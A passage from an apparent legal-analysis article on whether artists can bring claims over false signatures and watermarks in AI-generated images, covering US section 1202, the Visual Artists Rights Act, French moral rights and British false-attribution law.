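Getty met only one of these requirements. Judge Thompson accepted its allegation that Stability knew its models produced false watermarks. But Getty seemed to concede in its complaint that the watermarks were accidental by-products of training, because the model had memorised them. She therefore dismissed the claim and gave Getty two weeks to amend it. For contrast, she cited a case in which a company had allegedly added a false notice to its website to hide that it had copied a rival's computer code.

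A cartoonist would run into the same problem. After Andrew Deck contacted OpenAI, the company knew that some of its signatures were false, but nobody has suggested that it wanted them to help anyone infringe a copyright. The Parton cartoon doesn't appear to copy any drawing by Loper, so it is hard to identify an infringement that the signature could help. If anything, the signature reveals the copying that OpenAI may have done in training rather than concealing it.

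Section 1202(b), which covers removing or altering author information, is a little easier for the plaintiff. The defendant must have removed or altered the information intentionally, but need only have had reasonable grounds to know that this would help or hide infringement. Andersen and the other artists argued that training strips signatures and captions from pictures. Judge Orrick dismissed that claim for good in 2024 because the artists hadn't alleged that Stable Diffusion produced an identical copy of any of their works. In his view, leaving a signature off a different picture doesn't remove it from the original. He acknowledged that the question was unsettled, and a federal court in Texas has rejected the identical-copy requirement.

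If ChatGPT returned one of Loper's real cartoons without his signature, he could try a removal claim. But the BLOPER cartoon is a new picture with his signature added, so only the ban on false information could apply.

Neither rule requires a commercial purpose. A plaintiff can ask for $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, compared with the $750 minimum under California's publicity statute. An artist with evidence of intent, such as an email from an engineer who kept the signatures so that customers would mistake the pictures for licensed work, would have a valuable claim. Without such evidence, the claim would probably end as Getty's did.

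### The Visual Artists Rights Act

On a first reading, the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 seems to fit Loper's case. It gives the author of a work of visual art the right to prevent the use of his or her name as the author of "any work of visual art which he or she did not create". The artist doesn't have to prove a commercial purpose, confusion or an intent to infringe, and doesn't have to register anything before suing.

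The definition of a "work of visual art" is the problem. It covers paintings, drawings, prints and sculptures that exist in a single copy, or in a limited edition of up to 200 copies that the artist has signed and numbered. Photographs count only if the photographer made them for exhibition. Congress left out posters, books, magazines, electronic publications, advertising and merchandise, among other things, because it wanted to protect original art without interfering with publishing.

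Loper could probably rely on the act if he draws his cartoons on paper, since each original would be a single copy. But the falsely signed picture has to be a work of visual art too, and the Parton cartoon began as a digital file that people have copied thousands of times. The definition also excludes any work that copyright doesn't protect, which probably rules out a picture that ChatGPT made from a one-line prompt, even if it were printed only once.

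By contrast, a human forger who drew a single cartoon in ink, signed it BLOPER and hung it in a café would probably violate the act, even if the drawing wasn't for sale. The act doesn't cover a forgery posted online, even though millions more people might see it. The right also ends when the artist dies, so the heirs of George Booth or Saul Steinberg can't rely on it.

### France and Britain

France's intellectual property code gives authors a right to respect for their name, authorship and work, and an artist doesn't have to prove commercial use to enforce it. It is a moral right, which protects the author's personal connection with the work and can't be sold. The code makes the right perpetual and lets heirs enforce it, although Actu Alt Plus describes the protection as lasting for life.

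This right may not cover a work the artist had nothing to do with. The code protects authors in relation to their own works, so an artist who complains about someone else's drawing may have to rely on the general French rules that protect a person's name and reputation. Those rules don't require a commercial purpose either. France also has an 1895 criminal law against fraudulently putting another artist's name on a painting, drawing, sculpture, engraving or piece of music. Fraud would be difficult to prove against a company whose software added the name by accident.

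An American cartoonist might be able to use French law if a signed picture reached people in France. In 1991 France's highest court let the heirs of the American film director John Huston rely on French moral rights to object to a colourised version of *The Asphalt Jungle* on French television, even though the company that owned the American copyright had approved the colouring. That case concerned changes to a film Huston had made, however, whereas Loper would be denying that he drew the cartoon.

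Section 84 of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 fits his complaint more closely. It gives a person the right not to have an artistic work falsely attributed to them as its author. In 1998 the politician and diarist Alan Clark won a case under this section against the publisher of the *Evening Standard*, which had run a spoof diary under his name and photograph. The newspaper had named the real author in the introduction, but the judge thought that many readers would miss it. A person can infringe the right by issuing falsely signed copies to the public or exhibiting them, even if they aren't selling anything. A British court would still have to decide whether OpenAI issues a picture "to the public" when it sends it to one user, or whether only the person who posts it does.
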